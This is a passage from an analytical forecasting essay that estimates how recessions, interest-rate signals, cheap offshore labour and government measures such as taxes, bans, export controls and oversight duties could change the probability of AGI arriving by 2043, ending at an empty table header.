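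The model also rules out what Whitfill and colleagues call a software-only singularity, in which AI improves its own software so fast that progress no longer depends on more compute. Christiano and Sanders disagreed about whether this could happen. If a slump begins after AI can do most of the research, it might hardly delay AGI, provided that the research needs few experiments. But if experiments are the main constraint, progress would still depend on the supply of chips, however many AI researchers there were.

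### Temporary slumps and permanent slowdowns

The proportional relationship makes it possible to estimate the delay from a slump of any length. Let L be the length of the slump in years, and f the growth rate of compute during it as a fraction of the normal rate. If growth then returns to normal, and AGI was not due during the slump,

delay = (1 − f) × L.

A three-year slump therefore delays AGI by a year and a half if it halves the growth rate, and by three years if it stops growth altogether. The delay is shorter if companies later make up some of the investment they postponed. If algorithms keep improving at the old rate, a k of 0.95 cuts the delay roughly in half.

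The delay from a permanent slowdown depends on how far away AGI is. If growth halves for good, the remaining time doubles, so the delay is two years if AGI was two years away and ten years if it was ten. An ordinary recession therefore matters much less than a lasting change in how much investors are willing to spend.

This may be the best reason for the essayist's interest in secular stagnation. But slow economic growth is only a rough guide to investment in one technology, and investors might even put more money into AI when they see few good opportunities elsewhere. The essayist acknowledged that a transformation could still happen during stagnation, citing the arrival of the internet in the 1990s.

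Some of the slowdown may also be in the prior already, since Cotra's 2022 forecast allowed for slower growth in spending on training.

### Past slumps

The 40% fall in patent applications during the Depression gives a rough upper estimate of how long a temporary slump would delay AGI. If AI research advanced at 60% of its normal rate for ten years, the delay would be four years. This is probably too high because it assumes that research progress falls as much as patent applications do. A company that expects few customers may put off applying for a patent while continuing the research.

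A small recession can do lasting damage to research if the only funder cuts support in response. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders suggest that the short, mild recession of 1969 may have helped delay travel to other planets by decades, because Congress became less willing to pay for successors to the Apollo programme. That political decision outlasted the recession. AI research has more sources of money, so one government or investor has less power to stop it.

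AI has had slumps before, known as AI winters. *NLP Meets the World* (2025) recounts the computer scientist James Hendler's explanation that a cut in American government funding during the 1970s helped cause the winter of the 1980s. The effects took five to ten years to appear because projects that were already approved continued until they finished.

The same kind of lag would apply to a slump today, though it may be shorter. Companies finish data centres that are nearly complete, and they train next year's models on chips they bought this year. So a crash in 2027 might have little visible effect on AI until 2028 or 2029. Similarly, a crash in the last year or two before the 2043 deadline would probably come too late to affect whether AGI arrives by then.

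The earlier AI winters are weaker guides to the length of a delay. AI had few paying customers then, so little revenue could replace government grants when they were withdrawn. AI companies would enter a slump today with widely used products and a large stock of chips. But frontier research now needs far more money each year, so it is more exposed to a change in investors' expectations.

### The argument from interest rates

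Interest rates might also reflect investors' expectations about AGI. In January 2023, Chow, Halperin and Mazlish argued that if investors expected transformative AI soon, long-term real (inflation-adjusted) interest rates would be much higher than they were.

Their reasoning begins with saving. People who expect to be far richer in ten years have less reason to save today, and people who expect to be dead have no reason at all. In both cases they lend less and want to borrow more, which pushes up interest rates. Economists write the relationship as

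r = ρ + σg,

where r is the real interest rate, ρ is how much people discount the future (including the risk of death), g is the growth rate, and σ measures how strongly they prefer steady consumption to a lean present and a rich future. With ρ at 1% and σ at 1, growth of 2% a year gives a real rate of 3%. Growth of 30% gives 31%.

At the end of 2022, the real rate on 30-year US government bonds was 1.6%. Chow and colleagues built a model in which transformative AI has some chance of arriving each year. When it arrives, there is an 85% chance that growth jumps to 30% a year and a 15% chance of human extinction. The table shows how much expecting transformative AI should raise the 30-year real rate, according to the model.

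| Probability of transformative AI | Effect on the 30-year real rate |
|---|---|
| 10% by 2043 | +0.5 points |
| 20% by 2043 | +1.1 points |
| 45% by 2043 | +3 points |
| 50% by 2032 | +6.5 points |
| 50% by 2027 | +13 points |

Even when the chance of transformative AI is set to zero, the model gives a rate of 2.8%, which is higher than the actual 1.6%. Chow and colleagues therefore relied on how the rate differed between cases rather than on its level. They concluded that investors were clearly rejecting the idea that transformative AI would arrive within ten years, and did not seem to think it especially likely within 30 to 50. If investors were wrong, anyone who expected AI sooner could make a lot of money by betting that rates would rise.

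Chow and colleagues' strongest conclusion is about very early AGI dates, and their argument is much less useful for distinguishing between the forecasts that matter here. Based on interpolation in the table, the essay's prior of 24.8% should add about 1.5 percentage points to the 30-year rate, and its final estimate of 13.86% should add about 0.7. The difference is less than one point, while the same rate rose by two points in 2022 alone, which Chow and colleagues attributed mainly to inflation, the war in Ukraine and tighter monetary policy.

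The argument also concerns growth of 30% a year, which would double the economy in under three years. That is far more dramatic than AGI as most of these forecasts define it. The essayist's test is growth of 6% instead of 4%. With σ at 1, certainty that growth would rise by two points would add only two points to the real interest rate, and a 25% chance would add about half a point, or less if the change were many years away. Low interest rates in 2022 were therefore compatible with a fair chance of AGI that changed the economy slowly.

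### Objections and later tests

Some critics doubt that well-informed investors would move interest rates even if they expected AGI soon. They argue that a bet on rising rates ties up money until the world ends or everyone becomes so rich that the winnings hardly matter. Investors might spend more today instead, but no one investor can spend enough to change interest rates. Chow and colleagues answer that the bet pays off earlier, when other investors also come to expect AGI soon. It fails only if AGI arrives with so little warning that other investors don't see it coming.

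Chow and colleagues also considered whether the gains might go to a small elite, leaving everyone else with good reason to save. They thought this would weaken AI's upward effect on interest rates but not remove it, because wealthy people have the most influence on asset prices. Marginal Revolution's *Will transformative AI raise interest rates?* (2025) objects that the formula reduces economic growth to a single number when growth is not really one thing. Fear of a bad economy can also push rates down. When Chow and colleagues added a 20% chance of long-term stagnation by 2053, the effect of a 45% chance of transformative AI fell from about three percentage points to 2.1.

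The link between growth and interest rates has reasonable support. *Transformative AI, existential risk, and asset pricing* (Chow, Halperin and Mazlish, 2023), an academic version of the argument, used inflation-linked bonds from four countries and surveys of professional forecasters covering 89 countries. Higher expected growth went with higher long-term real rates. According to the paper, share prices are harder to interpret because fast growth raises future profits but also raises the interest rate that investors use to discount them, and a risk of extinction lowers prices.

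Direct tests of how bond investors react to AI have given confusing results. In *Pricing Transformative AI*, Andrews and Farboodi (2025) found that yields on US government bonds fell by more than 0.12 percentage points on average around major AI releases in 2023 and 2024, and stayed lower for at least 15 trading days. Yields should have risen if the new models had made investors expect transformative AI sooner. Andrews and Farboodi concluded that investors had come to expect slower growth, a lower chance of extreme outcomes, or both.

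Björkegren (2025) points out in *Market Beliefs about Open vs. Closed AI* that these effects add up to a surprisingly large total. If they reflect a change in beliefs about extreme outcomes, investors lowered their estimate of the yearly chance of such an outcome by three percentage points. Their estimate must then have started above 3%, higher than the 2% that Chow and colleagues took from Cotra's forecast for the years before 2030.

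Björkegren extended the test to 47 releases, adding many open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Yields fell by about 0.1 points around the typical closed release and rose by about 0.1 around the typical open one. Across all releases, the effect was roughly zero. The effect did not clearly vary with how capable the model was, or with whether Metaculus forecasters had moved their date for AGI closer or further away. The lack of a clear link to the Metaculus forecasts counts against using bond yields as a running measure of the probability of AGI, although 47 releases is a small sample and other news may have moved yields on the same days.

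### What higher rates in 2026 mean

Real rates have risen since the argument first appeared. The 10-year US real rate was 1.6% at the end of 2022 and 2.92% on November 16, 2026, according to EconoTimes' *U.S. Real Treasury Yield Reaches 2.92%, Setting a Benchmark for Bitcoin* (2026). In Chow and colleagues' model, a 1.3-point increase in the 30-year rate would match a rise in the probability of transformative AI by 2043 from zero to a little over 20%. But the 10-year rate had been 2.63% ten days earlier. On the same scale, that increase would match a rise of four or five percentage points in the probability, with no obvious AI news to justify it.

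Higher yields have several other explanations. Kiplinger's *The AI Boom Is Fueling The Economy* attributes them to technology companies' heavy borrowing for data centres. Such borrowing would raise rates even if AGI never came, because lenders would be responding to demand for loans rather than the prospect of enormous wealth.

The economist Robin Brooks blames government debt instead. In *How the AI Sell-Off Reveals Fiscal Strain* (2026), he treated the November sell-off as a natural experiment. If AI had pushed up long-term yields, he reasoned, those yields should have fallen when investors began to doubt the build-out. Two-year and ten-year yields did fall that week, but the rate investors demanded for a ten-year loan starting ten years later did not. Brooks also noted that corporate borrowing was far below its level in the technology bubble of the early 2000s.

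That forward rate covers roughly 2036 to 2046, the period when many forecasters expect AGI. It did not move, which suggests that the sell-off did not change bond investors' view of those years very much, though we can't infer from this what that view was. One reader of Brooks's post objected that companies had kept borrowing after their shares fell, so the pressure on long-term rates remained.

Yields can also fall for reasons that have little to do with growth. In October, according to MarketWatch's *The bond market now has an even bigger fear* (2026), investors sold AI shares and bought government bonds for safety, which lowered yields. In November, yields rose again because investors feared that the Federal Reserve would raise interest rates to slow inflation.

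Interest rates therefore justify at most a small adjustment to the prior. They may matter more as a cause of delay than as evidence about when AGI will arrive. Whatever the reason for the increase, higher rates make borrowing for data centres more expensive, and the companies that depend on loans suffered most in November.

### A worked estimate

We can now calculate the discount for a slump from its probability, its effect on compute and the distribution of AGI arrival dates. The estimate below treats the starting forecasts as if they assumed no slump.

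| Input | Value | Basis |
|---|---|---|
| Severe recession beginning before 2040 | 14% | The essay's 20% in 20 years, scaled to 13 years at a constant yearly risk |
| AI investment slump without a severe recession, beginning before 2040 | 30% | Assumption |
| Both happen | 0% | Assumption, for simplicity |
| Effect of a severe recession on compute | No growth for three years | Assumption |
| Effect of an AI investment slump on compute | Half the normal growth for three years | Assumption |
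| Relationship between compute and progress | Proportional | Whitfill and colleagues |
| Resulting delays | 3 years and 1.5 years | Calculated |

The expert panel's figures from the Forecasting Research Institute give about 25.5% by January 2043, before rounding. Their forecast rises by about 1.8 points a year around that date, so a three-year delay costs 5.5 points and a delay of a year and a half costs 2.7. Multiplying by the probabilities gives

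(0.14 × 5.5) + (0.30 × 2.7) = 1.6 points,

which lowers the forecast from 25.5% to 23.9%. The same inputs lower the essay's prior from 24.8% to 23.8% and the Metaculus forecast from about 88% to 86.6%.

The 30% is the least certain input, but it doesn't affect the answer much. If an AI investment slump were certain whenever there was no severe recession, the experts' forecast would still be 22.3%. If algorithms kept improving at their old rate during a slump, the original 1.6-point reduction would shrink to about 0.8 points.

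If the essay's 36% is read as a probability and its 0.5 as a proportional reduction, they would lower the experts' forecast to 20.9%. A delay of two and a half years would lower it by the same amount if the delay were certain. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders's 5% discount gives 24.2%, close to the worked estimate, although they based the discount on a rarer and more damaging event.

A permanent slowdown would lower the forecasts much more than a temporary slump. If the growth of compute halves in January 2029 and never recovers, seven years of normal progress take 14, so AGI arrives by January 2043 only if it would otherwise have arrived by January 2036. If the experts' probability rises evenly from zero in 2027 to 20% in January 2040, their forecast drops from 25.5% to about 14%. The Metaculus forecast drops from 88% to about 73%. Each 10% chance of such a slowdown therefore lowers the experts'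 forecast by 1.2 percentage points and the Metaculus forecast by 1.5, about as much as all the temporary slumps in the table combined.

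## Does cheap human labour slow the arrival of AGI?

Cheap labour could slow AGI by giving firms less reason to replace workers with machines, whereas a slump would leave AI companies with less money for research. The 2023 essay treats cheap labour as its largest headwind, with an 88% chance that work will keep moving to low-wage countries and a weight of 0.7.

The essayist names three developments that could end this trend: poor countries running out of spare workers, several large ones growing rich at unprecedented speed, or rich countries bringing the work home. The essayist puts the chances of avoiding these at 85%, 99% and 80% respectively, and averages them to get 88%.

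But any one of the three would end the trend, so outsourcing continues only if none of them happens. If they are independent, the chance of that is 0.85 × 0.99 × 0.80, or 67%. Even if they are correlated, it can't be 88%, because it can't exceed the chance of avoiding the most likely one, which is 80%. With 67% in place of 88%, the reconstructed scenario formula gives 9.5% instead of 7.5%.

### Why cheap labour may last

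The essayist bases the argument on how slowly countries develop. Moving an industry to a poorer country means building supply chains and training workers, which takes years, sometimes a generation. Singapore started with manufacturing in the 1960s and became a centre of finance and technology by the 1990s. Vietnam is now moving from food and textiles into electronics. Bangladesh began its industrial policy around 1980, and clothing still made up 87% of its exports when the essayist wrote. India, Pakistan, Bangladesh and Nigeria together have over two billion people and low average incomes. The essayist regards Singapore's growth as the best case and thinks it extremely unlikely that several such countries will match it within 20 years.

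This is a good reason to expect plenty of cheap labour in 2043, but it doesn't show how much cheap labour holds back AI. One of the essayist's examples suggests that other obstacles matter too. American fast-food restaurants have been slow to automate their cooking, and low wages in Bangladesh can't explain that, because the restaurants can't send their cooking abroad.

### How long a delay can low wages cause?

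A firm has a reason to replace a worker once a machine can do the same job for less. *The AI boom hasn't stopped U.S. companies from hiring cheap offshore labor* (Rogelberg, 2026) reports that call-centre workers earn about $243 to $1,948 a month in the Philippines, against an average of $2,866 in the United States. The US average is nearly twelve times the bottom of the Philippine range.

Suppose the cost of using AI for this work falls by the same factor every year. AI then undercuts the American worker first and the Filipino worker later, and the time between the two is

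delay = ln(higher wage / lower wage) / ln(yearly factor by which AI gets cheaper).

The table applies this to the twelvefold gap. The last column shows how much the delay would reduce the 24.8% prior under the essay's straight-line scaling, if AGI counted as having arrived only once AI cost less than the cheapest of these workers.

| Fall in the cost of AI | Delay | Proportional reduction |
|---|---|---|
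| 15% a year | 15 years | 0.70 |
| 26% a year (100-fold in 15 years, the most that Allyn-Feuer and Sanders expected from hardware) | 8 years | 0.37 |
| Half each year | 3.6 years | 0.16 |
| 3.5-fold each year (Whitfill and colleagues' estimate for algorithms alone) | 2 years | 0.09 |

If the essay's weight of 0.7 is read as a proportional reduction, it therefore requires AI to get cheaper by only about 15% a year. That rate may be reasonable for robots that sew shirts or cut hair, since motors and grippers don't improve as fast as software. It is much too slow for office work if algorithms keep improving at close to their recent pace. The formula also leaves out the cost of reorganising a business around AI, which could add years in both rich and poor countries.

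### Two sudden losses of cheap labour

Employers have abruptly lost cheap workers a few times in history, and economists can study these cases to see whether the employers turned to machines. In *When the Levee Breaks*, Hornbeck and Naidu (2013) studied the Mississippi flood of 1927, which covered 26,000 square miles of the American South. White landowners there depended on low-paid Black workers and used favours and threats to keep them. After the flood, planters controlled many of the refugee camps, where guards beat people and forced them to work, and many Black families left the area permanently.

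Hornbeck and Naidu followed 163 counties from 1900 to 1970, comparing flooded counties with others in the same state with similar histories. By 1930, the Black share of the population had fallen by 14% in flooded counties relative to the others, and it did not recover. By 1940, the flooded counties had substantially more farm machinery by value, and the gap kept growing. The change was slow, however. Flooded counties had gained only about 0.04 more tractors per farm than the others by 1940, and 0.62 more by 1970.

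Farmers mechanised because they had lost their workers, not simply to replace equipment the flood had destroyed. If they had only been replacing equipment, the gap between flooded counties and others should have opened at once and then closed as farmers elsewhere replaced their own old machines. Counties near other large southern rivers, which did not flood in 1927, showed no similar shift. The value of farmland did not jump after the flood, which suggests that landowners had been right to think the old system paid them well.

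In the second case, the US government ended the bracero agreements at the end of 1964, hoping to raise the wages and employment of American farm workers. Under the agreements, farms had hired almost half a million Mexican workers a year for seasonal jobs. Clemens, Lewis and Postel (2017), in *Immigration Restrictions as Active Labor Market Policy*, compared states by the share of braceros in their seasonal farm workforce in 1955. In the six most exposed states, braceros had made up about a third of that workforce in the late 1950s.

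The economists' model predicted that wages in a typical exposed state would rise by about 12% if farms kept the same equipment and crops. But wages there rose no faster than elsewhere, and farms did not hire noticeably more Americans. Tomato growers in California instead bought harvesting machines, which had been available since the late 1950s and roughly doubled the harvest per worker, but which few growers had wanted until then. Ohio, which lost almost no braceros, had no comparable rush to mechanise.

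Growers of asparagus, strawberries, lettuce, celery and pickling cucumbers had no such machine to buy. Output of these crops fell in the exposed states relative to other states and stayed lower for years.

### Buying machines and inventing them

Both cases support the essayist's view that cheap labour slows the adoption of machines, but they give much less support to the idea that it slows invention. By the 1920s engineers had shown that machines could pick cotton, and by the 1940s that they could thin sugar beets. They also had a working tomato harvester while braceros were still plentiful. For lettuce and celery, the sudden shortage of workers did not lead to a new machine in time to save the harvests.

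A larger and longer labour shortage might have done more to encourage invention. Hornbeck and Naidu thought the flood was probably too small to do so, and they cite economic historians who argue that cheap labour can discourage invention. Neither study tests what would happen if labour became expensive everywhere for decades.

The link between cheap labour and invention is also weaker for AI than for farm machinery, because a company can sell the same AI model in San Francisco and Dhaka, while a tomato harvester has to suit a particular crop and field. The company's reward for inventing a better model depends heavily on the most expensive workers the model can help or replace, such as American programmers and lawyers. Cheap labour elsewhere makes the total market smaller but doesn't remove its most valuable part.

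### Call centres and coding in 2026

Outsourced office work is a more direct test than farming, because AI can already do some of it. In July 2025, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said some jobs would be "totally, totally gone", citing customer support as the clearest example. By May 2026 he was "delighted to be wrong" about how quickly jobs would disappear, according to HCAMag's *AI was supposed to gut the outsourcing industry. So far, it hasn't*.

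The Philippine outsourcing industry employed about 1.9 million people in 2025, 3.7% more than the year before. The Straits Times' *AI was supposed to kill this industry* (2026) reports that contact centres and related services accounted for roughly 60,000 of the new jobs. The industry has cut its target for 2028 from 2.5 million jobs to at most 2.14 million, but the old target would have required growth of 9.6% a year.

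Torsten Slok, chief economist at the investment firm Apollo, thinks AI is helping the industry to grow. He argues, as Rogelberg reports, that AI makes each call cheaper, so companies buy more of them, much as more efficient steam engines increased the demand for coal. This is possible, but we can't tell from job totals, because hiring might have been even faster without AI. Ammachchi (2026), in *The Philippine Paradox*, notes that the country's revenue from exported services is still rising while job growth slows, as one would expect if each worker were handling more work.

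A study of over 5,000 support agents found that an AI assistant raised their hourly output by 14%. About 12% fewer agents can then handle the same number of calls, so employment grows only if the volume of work rises by more than 14%. The assistant also reduces the cost of human service, which makes it harder for a fully automated system to compete on price.

Hiring has been weaker in coding and other computer services. India's top IT firms added only 17 employees on net in the first nine months of the 2026 fiscal year, according to the trade site Outsource Accelerator. Hiring then picked up, and the five largest firms added 16,055 people between April and September 2026. But experts cited in Business Standard's *IT companies add 16,055 employees in H1FY27, but demand remains weak* (2026) say that hiring remains subdued and that AI is changing the jobs.

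Prices may be a better measure than headcounts of how far firms have adopted AI. Clients now expect Indian outsourcing firms to do more for much less money, and the firms increasingly charge for results instead of hours, according to *AI Reshapes India's IT Services Sector Contracts* (Deccan Chronicle, 2026). Yet the large firms mostly kept or improved their profit margins between July and September. *India's IT firms hold margins as AI gains offset cost pressures* (Dhruvaraj, 2026) attributes this partly to productivity gains from AI.

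Firms in low-wage countries are already using AI, so a client who hires them is often buying human labour and AI together. In these cases outsourcing is one of the ways AI reaches customers, though the essay treats it as an alternative to automation. AI is still a long way from replacing the workers. The Philippine outsourcing industry kept hiring even after the Brookings Institution estimated that 86% of customer-service tasks had high potential for automation.

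American politicians could still bring some of the work back to the United States, though the essayist thought this unlikely. The proposed Keep Call Centers in America Act and a related bill would create a public list of companies that move call-centre jobs abroad and deny them federal grants and contracts. Both bills were still in committee in mid-2026, according to HCAMag. If such laws brought the jobs back, employers would have to pay American wages and would have more reason to automate, as the tomato growers did.

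### Four smaller scenarios

In the reconstructed formula, the essay's remaining labour and consumer scenarios (three headwinds and one tailwind) together subtract only 1.6 percentage points from its result.

The first headwind is that skilled professions will keep creating work that AI doesn't do (70%, weight 0.15), such as legal specialities in cybersecurity or AI property rights. This new work could preserve many jobs for a time. But to stay ahead of AGI, as the contest defines it, a profession would have to invent tasks faster than people could train AGI to do them.

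Demand for human-made goods (40%, weight 0.1) has even less to do with capability. The essayist expected this demand to come mainly from wealthier buyers, while most people would choose the cheaper product.

Falling consumer confidence (20%, weight 0.25) would delay AGI mainly by causing a recession. The essay already has a recession scenario, so a forecaster who subtracts both in full counts some of the same recessions twice.

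In the tailwind scenario, AI causes lasting unemployment and firms invest the savings in more AI. The essayist gives this a weight of 0.25 and a probability of 30%, from a 40% chance that skill mismatches will affect most of the labour force multiplied by a 75% chance of substantial investment in technology that brings AGI closer. But AI that disrupts most people's work must already be very capable, so the unemployment would be more a sign that AGI is near than a cause of its arrival. Unemployment would also push wages down, which the essayist acknowledges could slow automation by making people cheaper to hire.

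### Where the outsourcing headwind belongs

Outsourcing should get almost no weight in a forecast that uses the contest's definition of AGI, which concerns only what AI can do. It could reduce the revenue that pays for research, but AI companies can earn a great deal in rich countries before they need to compete with the world's cheapest workers. Outsourcing should also get almost no weight under the essayist's own price test, which compares AI with a liveable wage in a rich country.

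Cheap human labour could help to meet the essayist's economic tests, even if it slows AGI. If poor countries industrialise quickly, world growth rises towards the 6% test without any help from AI. Outsourcing can also help to meet the test of a 40% fall in a large sector's labour if one counts only workers in rich countries, since jobs that move abroad disappear from those countries' statistics.

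A large weight makes sense only if AGI has to take over most paid work worldwide, including physical work in poor countries. Even then, the size of the reduction depends on how fast automation gets cheaper. Suppose the forecast for this outcome is 24.8% before accounting for outsourcing, and there is a 67% chance that outsourcing continues. The forecast falls to 22.1% if the cost of automation halves every year, and to 18.6% if the cost falls by only 26% a year, which may be closer to the truth for robots. The essay's weight of 0.7 would lower the forecast from 24.8% to 13.1%.

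## How much could governments slow or speed AGI?

Governments can affect AGI more directly than cheap labour can, because a law can forbid the research. Yet the 2023 essay's four government scenarios together subtract only 2.8 percentage points from the result in the reconstructed formula. If we instead read the weights as proportional reductions, the scenarios lower the 24.8% prior to 20.0%.

### The essay's four scenarios

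The most likely of the four is that governments will tax AI profits or restrict the sale of AI products (60%, weight 0.2). The essayist points to taxes on cigarettes, carbon and oil companies' windfall profits, which governments can introduce within a few years once an issue seems pressing. Taxing AI is also politically easier than taxing people. But the harm AI does is hard to measure, and AI is harder to define than an oil company. The weight is low because the essayist expects AI to become cheap and widely available, much of it as open-source software.

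A tax would probably delay AGI by months. Suppose it permanently reduces the compute that companies can afford by 20%, and compute would otherwise double every year. Companies would then reach any given level of compute about four months later. A longer delay would require a tax that slows the growth of compute year after year.

Legal action over AI ownership or monopolies comes next (40%, weight 0.1). The essayist thinks such cases are likely within 20 years but lowers the probability because they take a long time to build and recent ones against technology companies have rarely succeeded. The essayist also thinks AGI development would continue regardless. The least likely scenario is that governments make AI a public good (5%, weight 0.05). Open-source software is already close to a public good, and people still make money from it.

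The 18% for government spending (weight 0.25) applies only if AI causes large-scale unemployment within ten years, or seems likely to. In that case, the essayist sees a 60% chance that most large economies will take on more debt than they did in the Second World War or the Covid pandemic. If they do, the essayist sees a 30% chance that the debt leads to a global recession, a weaker private sector or a series of currency crises. Multiplying the two gives 18%.

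If AI-driven unemployment, to which the essay gives a 40% chance, were the only trigger for the spending, the scenario's probability would be 0.40 × 18%, or 7.2%. Fear of unemployment can also trigger it, so the right figure is probably between 7.2% and 18%. Using 7.2% raises the reconstructed result by only 0.4 points.

The list has no scenario in which a government bans or pauses AI development, stops AI chip exports, or speeds AI up with subsidies, quicker permits or military contracts. The essayist considered prohibition, but thought that many governments cannot or will not block a technology when knowledge of it spreads so easily. An effective response might also need many countries to act together, which is unlikely to happen quickly.

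These are good reasons to give a ban a low probability, but it could still matter as much as the scenarios on the list. A 5% chance of a ban that rules out AGI by 2043 lowers a forecast as much as a 50% chance of a tax that makes AGI a tenth less likely.

### How long have past restraints lasted?

Allyn-Feuer and Sanders put much more weight on prohibition, estimating a 30% chance that regulation derails AGI. Unlike their war estimate, this is a single judgement that does not separate the chance that governments act from the chance that the action delays AGI past 2043. They gave a separate 10% chance of AI-caused delay, in which early AI systems slow progress themselves or advise people to do so.

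They expected more pressure to regulate as AGI gets closer. People will fear for their jobs when computers can think and talk and keep getting cheaper, and governments will see a threat to national security. People may also come to believe that AGI could destroy humanity, or that it is wrong to own and delete minds that can do human work.

As precedents, they listed technologies that people invented and then held back. The durations below run to 2026.

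| Technology | Period of restraint, as they date it | Length |
|---|---|---|
| Biological weapons | Since about the 1940s | About 80 years |
| Nuclear power | Since the 1970s | About 50 years |
| Human cloning | Since the 1990s | About 30 years |
| Editing genes that children inherit | Since about 2017 | About 9 years |
| Genetic tests sold directly to Americans | 2013 to 2017 | 4 years |

Three of the five restraints have lasted longer than the 16 years left before 2043, which suggests that a firm restraint on AI could easily last past that date. We can't infer from the list how likely governments are to impose one, because it includes only technologies that people did restrain. It probably also leaves out many short restraints that people have forgotten.

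The five cases also differ from AI commercially. Few people stood to make money from cloning humans, while AI companies already have large revenues. Nuclear power is a closer match, but restraint was only partial, and countries such as France went on building reactors. Similar restraint on AI would leave some developers free to continue. Biological weapons show how hard it can be to verify a ban, since the Soviet Union ran a large secret programme after signing the 1972 treaty against them.

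Public disapproval can also restrain AI development, as Geoffrey Miller argued in another entry in the Open Philanthropy contest, *A moral backlash against AI will probably slow down AGI development* (2023). If AI work becomes disreputable, companies may struggle to hire researchers or find sites for data centres, even where no law stops them. Cappelletti (2026), in *Sen. Bernie Sanders unveils bill to ban artificial superintelligence*, quotes employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind who support a ban on superintelligence, which is a sign of such a backlash inside the industry. But a backlash is also one of the main ways a ban could come about, so a forecaster who lowers the probability of AGI by the full effect of each counts some of the same delay twice.

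### Limits on development

In September 2026, Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar proposed the year's most drastic measure, *The Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act*. It would permanently prohibit anyone from developing or deploying superintelligence, and would pause advanced AI development until a new federal agency has clear rules and a process for reviewing models. Individuals who break the law could face up to 20 years in prison, and companies could be dissolved.

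The bill's ban on superintelligence would also cover AGI, because the bill defines superintelligence as AI that can "match or exceed" human cognitive performance across a broad range of tasks, or that could plan and carry out the disempowerment of humanity. AI that meets the contest's definition of AGI would almost certainly match people across a broad range of tasks. The ban has no end date, so if it held worldwide, it would rule out AGI by 2043 unless AGI had already arrived.

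Cappelletti reports that the bill is unlikely to pass the Republican-controlled Congress, which has struggled to agree on much weaker rules. The bill would make a worldwide ban a goal of US foreign policy, but it would bind only developers subject to US law.

In July 2026, the AI Futures Project proposed a slower path called *AI 2040: Plan A*. According to Axios' *First look* (2026), the plan would delay superintelligence to 2040 by slowing research, making AI companies more transparent and spreading power across more companies and countries. Rodriguez and Cox describe it as roughly a decade of slower, transparent development instead of a race. The AI Futures Project puts the chance that this plan or something like it will happen at 5% to 20%.

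The longest specific delay in any of these proposals is a decade, but much of it might come after AGI. Plan A would let development continue until AI outperforms top human experts, and then pause. By that point AI could probably do nearly all office work, though perhaps at a higher cost than human workers and without capable robots. A forecaster who uses the contest's definition should therefore check the capability level at which a limit applies, because a treaty that fully prevented superintelligence could still leave the date of AGI almost unchanged.

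### Oversight duties

Current laws and agreements mostly require developers to test and report on their models. Since August 2026, the EU's AI Act has let the European Commission evaluate general-purpose models, restrict their access to the European market, and fine their providers up to 3% of global turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to The Next Web's *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access, and fine providers 3%* (2026). In the United States, AI companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, a set of voluntary commitments, with President Trump on September 29, 2026. Reuters reported in *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* (2026) that six companies had agreed to form internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year.

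None of these duties limits how much compute a company may buy. They require money and staff time, and they can delay a release. But if the company works on its next model during each six-month review, every release comes six months late and the delay does not accumulate. The company can also use an unreleased model for its own research. By the contest's definition, AGI could exist before any regulator has approved it for sale.

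Regulation matters more to a forecast that requires AI to transform the economy. In *My AI Opinions*, Astral Codex Ten blogger Scott Alexander calls regulation a very strong argument for a long gap between AGI and its effects, and it accounts for almost all of the probability he gives to a gap of more than ten years. Yet he puts the regulatory delay for Waymo's driverless cars at only about five years, and notes that AI will not need government approval for some kinds of jobs.

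*Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) describes a survey in which experts expected a far longer gap. Their median date was 2047 for high-level machine intelligence, a milestone close to AGI, and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Regulation may explain little of those 69 years, but the gap shows that governments have much more room to delay the use of AI than its invention.

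### Export controls

Export controls are meant to slow a rival. The Council on Foreign Relations' *How 2026 Could Decide the Future of Artificial Intelligence* credits US chip controls with helping US firms to a seven-month lead over Chinese competitors, and calls them the only US tool that can slow China's AI development. In December 2025, President Trump allowed Nvidia to sell its advanced H200 chips to China. The Atlantic Council's *Eight ways AI will shape geopolitics in 2026* describes the decision as endorsing the view that America wins when the world builds AI with American technology. The Council on Foreign Relations estimates that looser controls could advance China's AI computing power by two to three years in 2026 alone.

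Chip export controls have a large effect on China but perhaps a small one on the date of AGI, which depends on whoever gets there first. If American firms are ahead, slowing the Chinese ones hardly changes the date. Tighter controls might even bring it forward slightly, because chips are scarce and American firms could buy the ones China doesn't get. The controls would delay AGI mainly if Chinese developers took the lead, or if competition from China makes American firms hurry.

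The US government has also restricted access to AI models themselves. On June 12, 2026, it suspended all foreign nationals' access to Anthropic's Mythos 5 and Fable 5 models, the Forecasting Research Institute reports. A rule like this can cut a developer off from foreign customers and bar some of its own employees from using its best models. It would slow research most at companies that depend on foreign staff.

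The seven-month lead also helps to estimate the effect of banning AGI research in the United States but not in China. If Chinese developers kept up their present pace, AGI would arrive about seven months later, which would take about one percentage point off the expert panel's 25.5% estimate for AGI by January 2043.

The delay could be much longer if export controls held Chinese developers back after American developers stopped. Suppose American firms are four years from AGI and Chinese firms are seven months behind them. If a chip shortage halved the pace of Chinese progress, Chinese firms would need a little over nine years, and AGI would arrive about five years later than it otherwise would. Chinese progress might also slow without American models and research to learn from. The effect of an American ban would therefore depend heavily on export controls, which may be why the Sanders and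 Casar bill calls for them.

### Support for AI

Governments can also speed up AGI. Some participants in the expert survey *Futures with Digital Minds* (2025) said that actions by the US federal government and the prospect of an AI race between the United States and China had shortened their timelines.

Governments could affect the pace of AGI through the electricity supply. Allyn-Feuer and Sanders note that a nuclear power station takes about a decade to plan, approve, build and connect. A thermal power station takes about four years to build and a renewable one about two. They thought that supplying one region with the output of 10 to 100 large power stations would require unprecedented cooperation from utilities, regulators and citizens. If AI companies have chips but no power to run them, faster permits would directly speed the growth of compute.

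Subsidies and military contracts would provide funding, as private investment does, and could continue when private investors withdraw. The same formula applies, but with a growth rate above normal. If government support made compute grow 20% faster for five years, AGI would arrive about a year earlier. That would raise the expert panel's forecast by about 1.8 percentage points.

A government can slow and speed AGI at the same time. Within a year, the US government has allowed exports of powerful chips, restricted access to powerful models and agreed on voluntary safety commitments. A list of only taxes, lawsuits and debt will make the net effect of government look more negative than it may be.

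### Will governments adopt a binding limit?

Forecasts of adoption vary mainly because the questions differ. The table puts the most demanding policy last.

| Policy | Probability | Forecasters |
|---|---|---|
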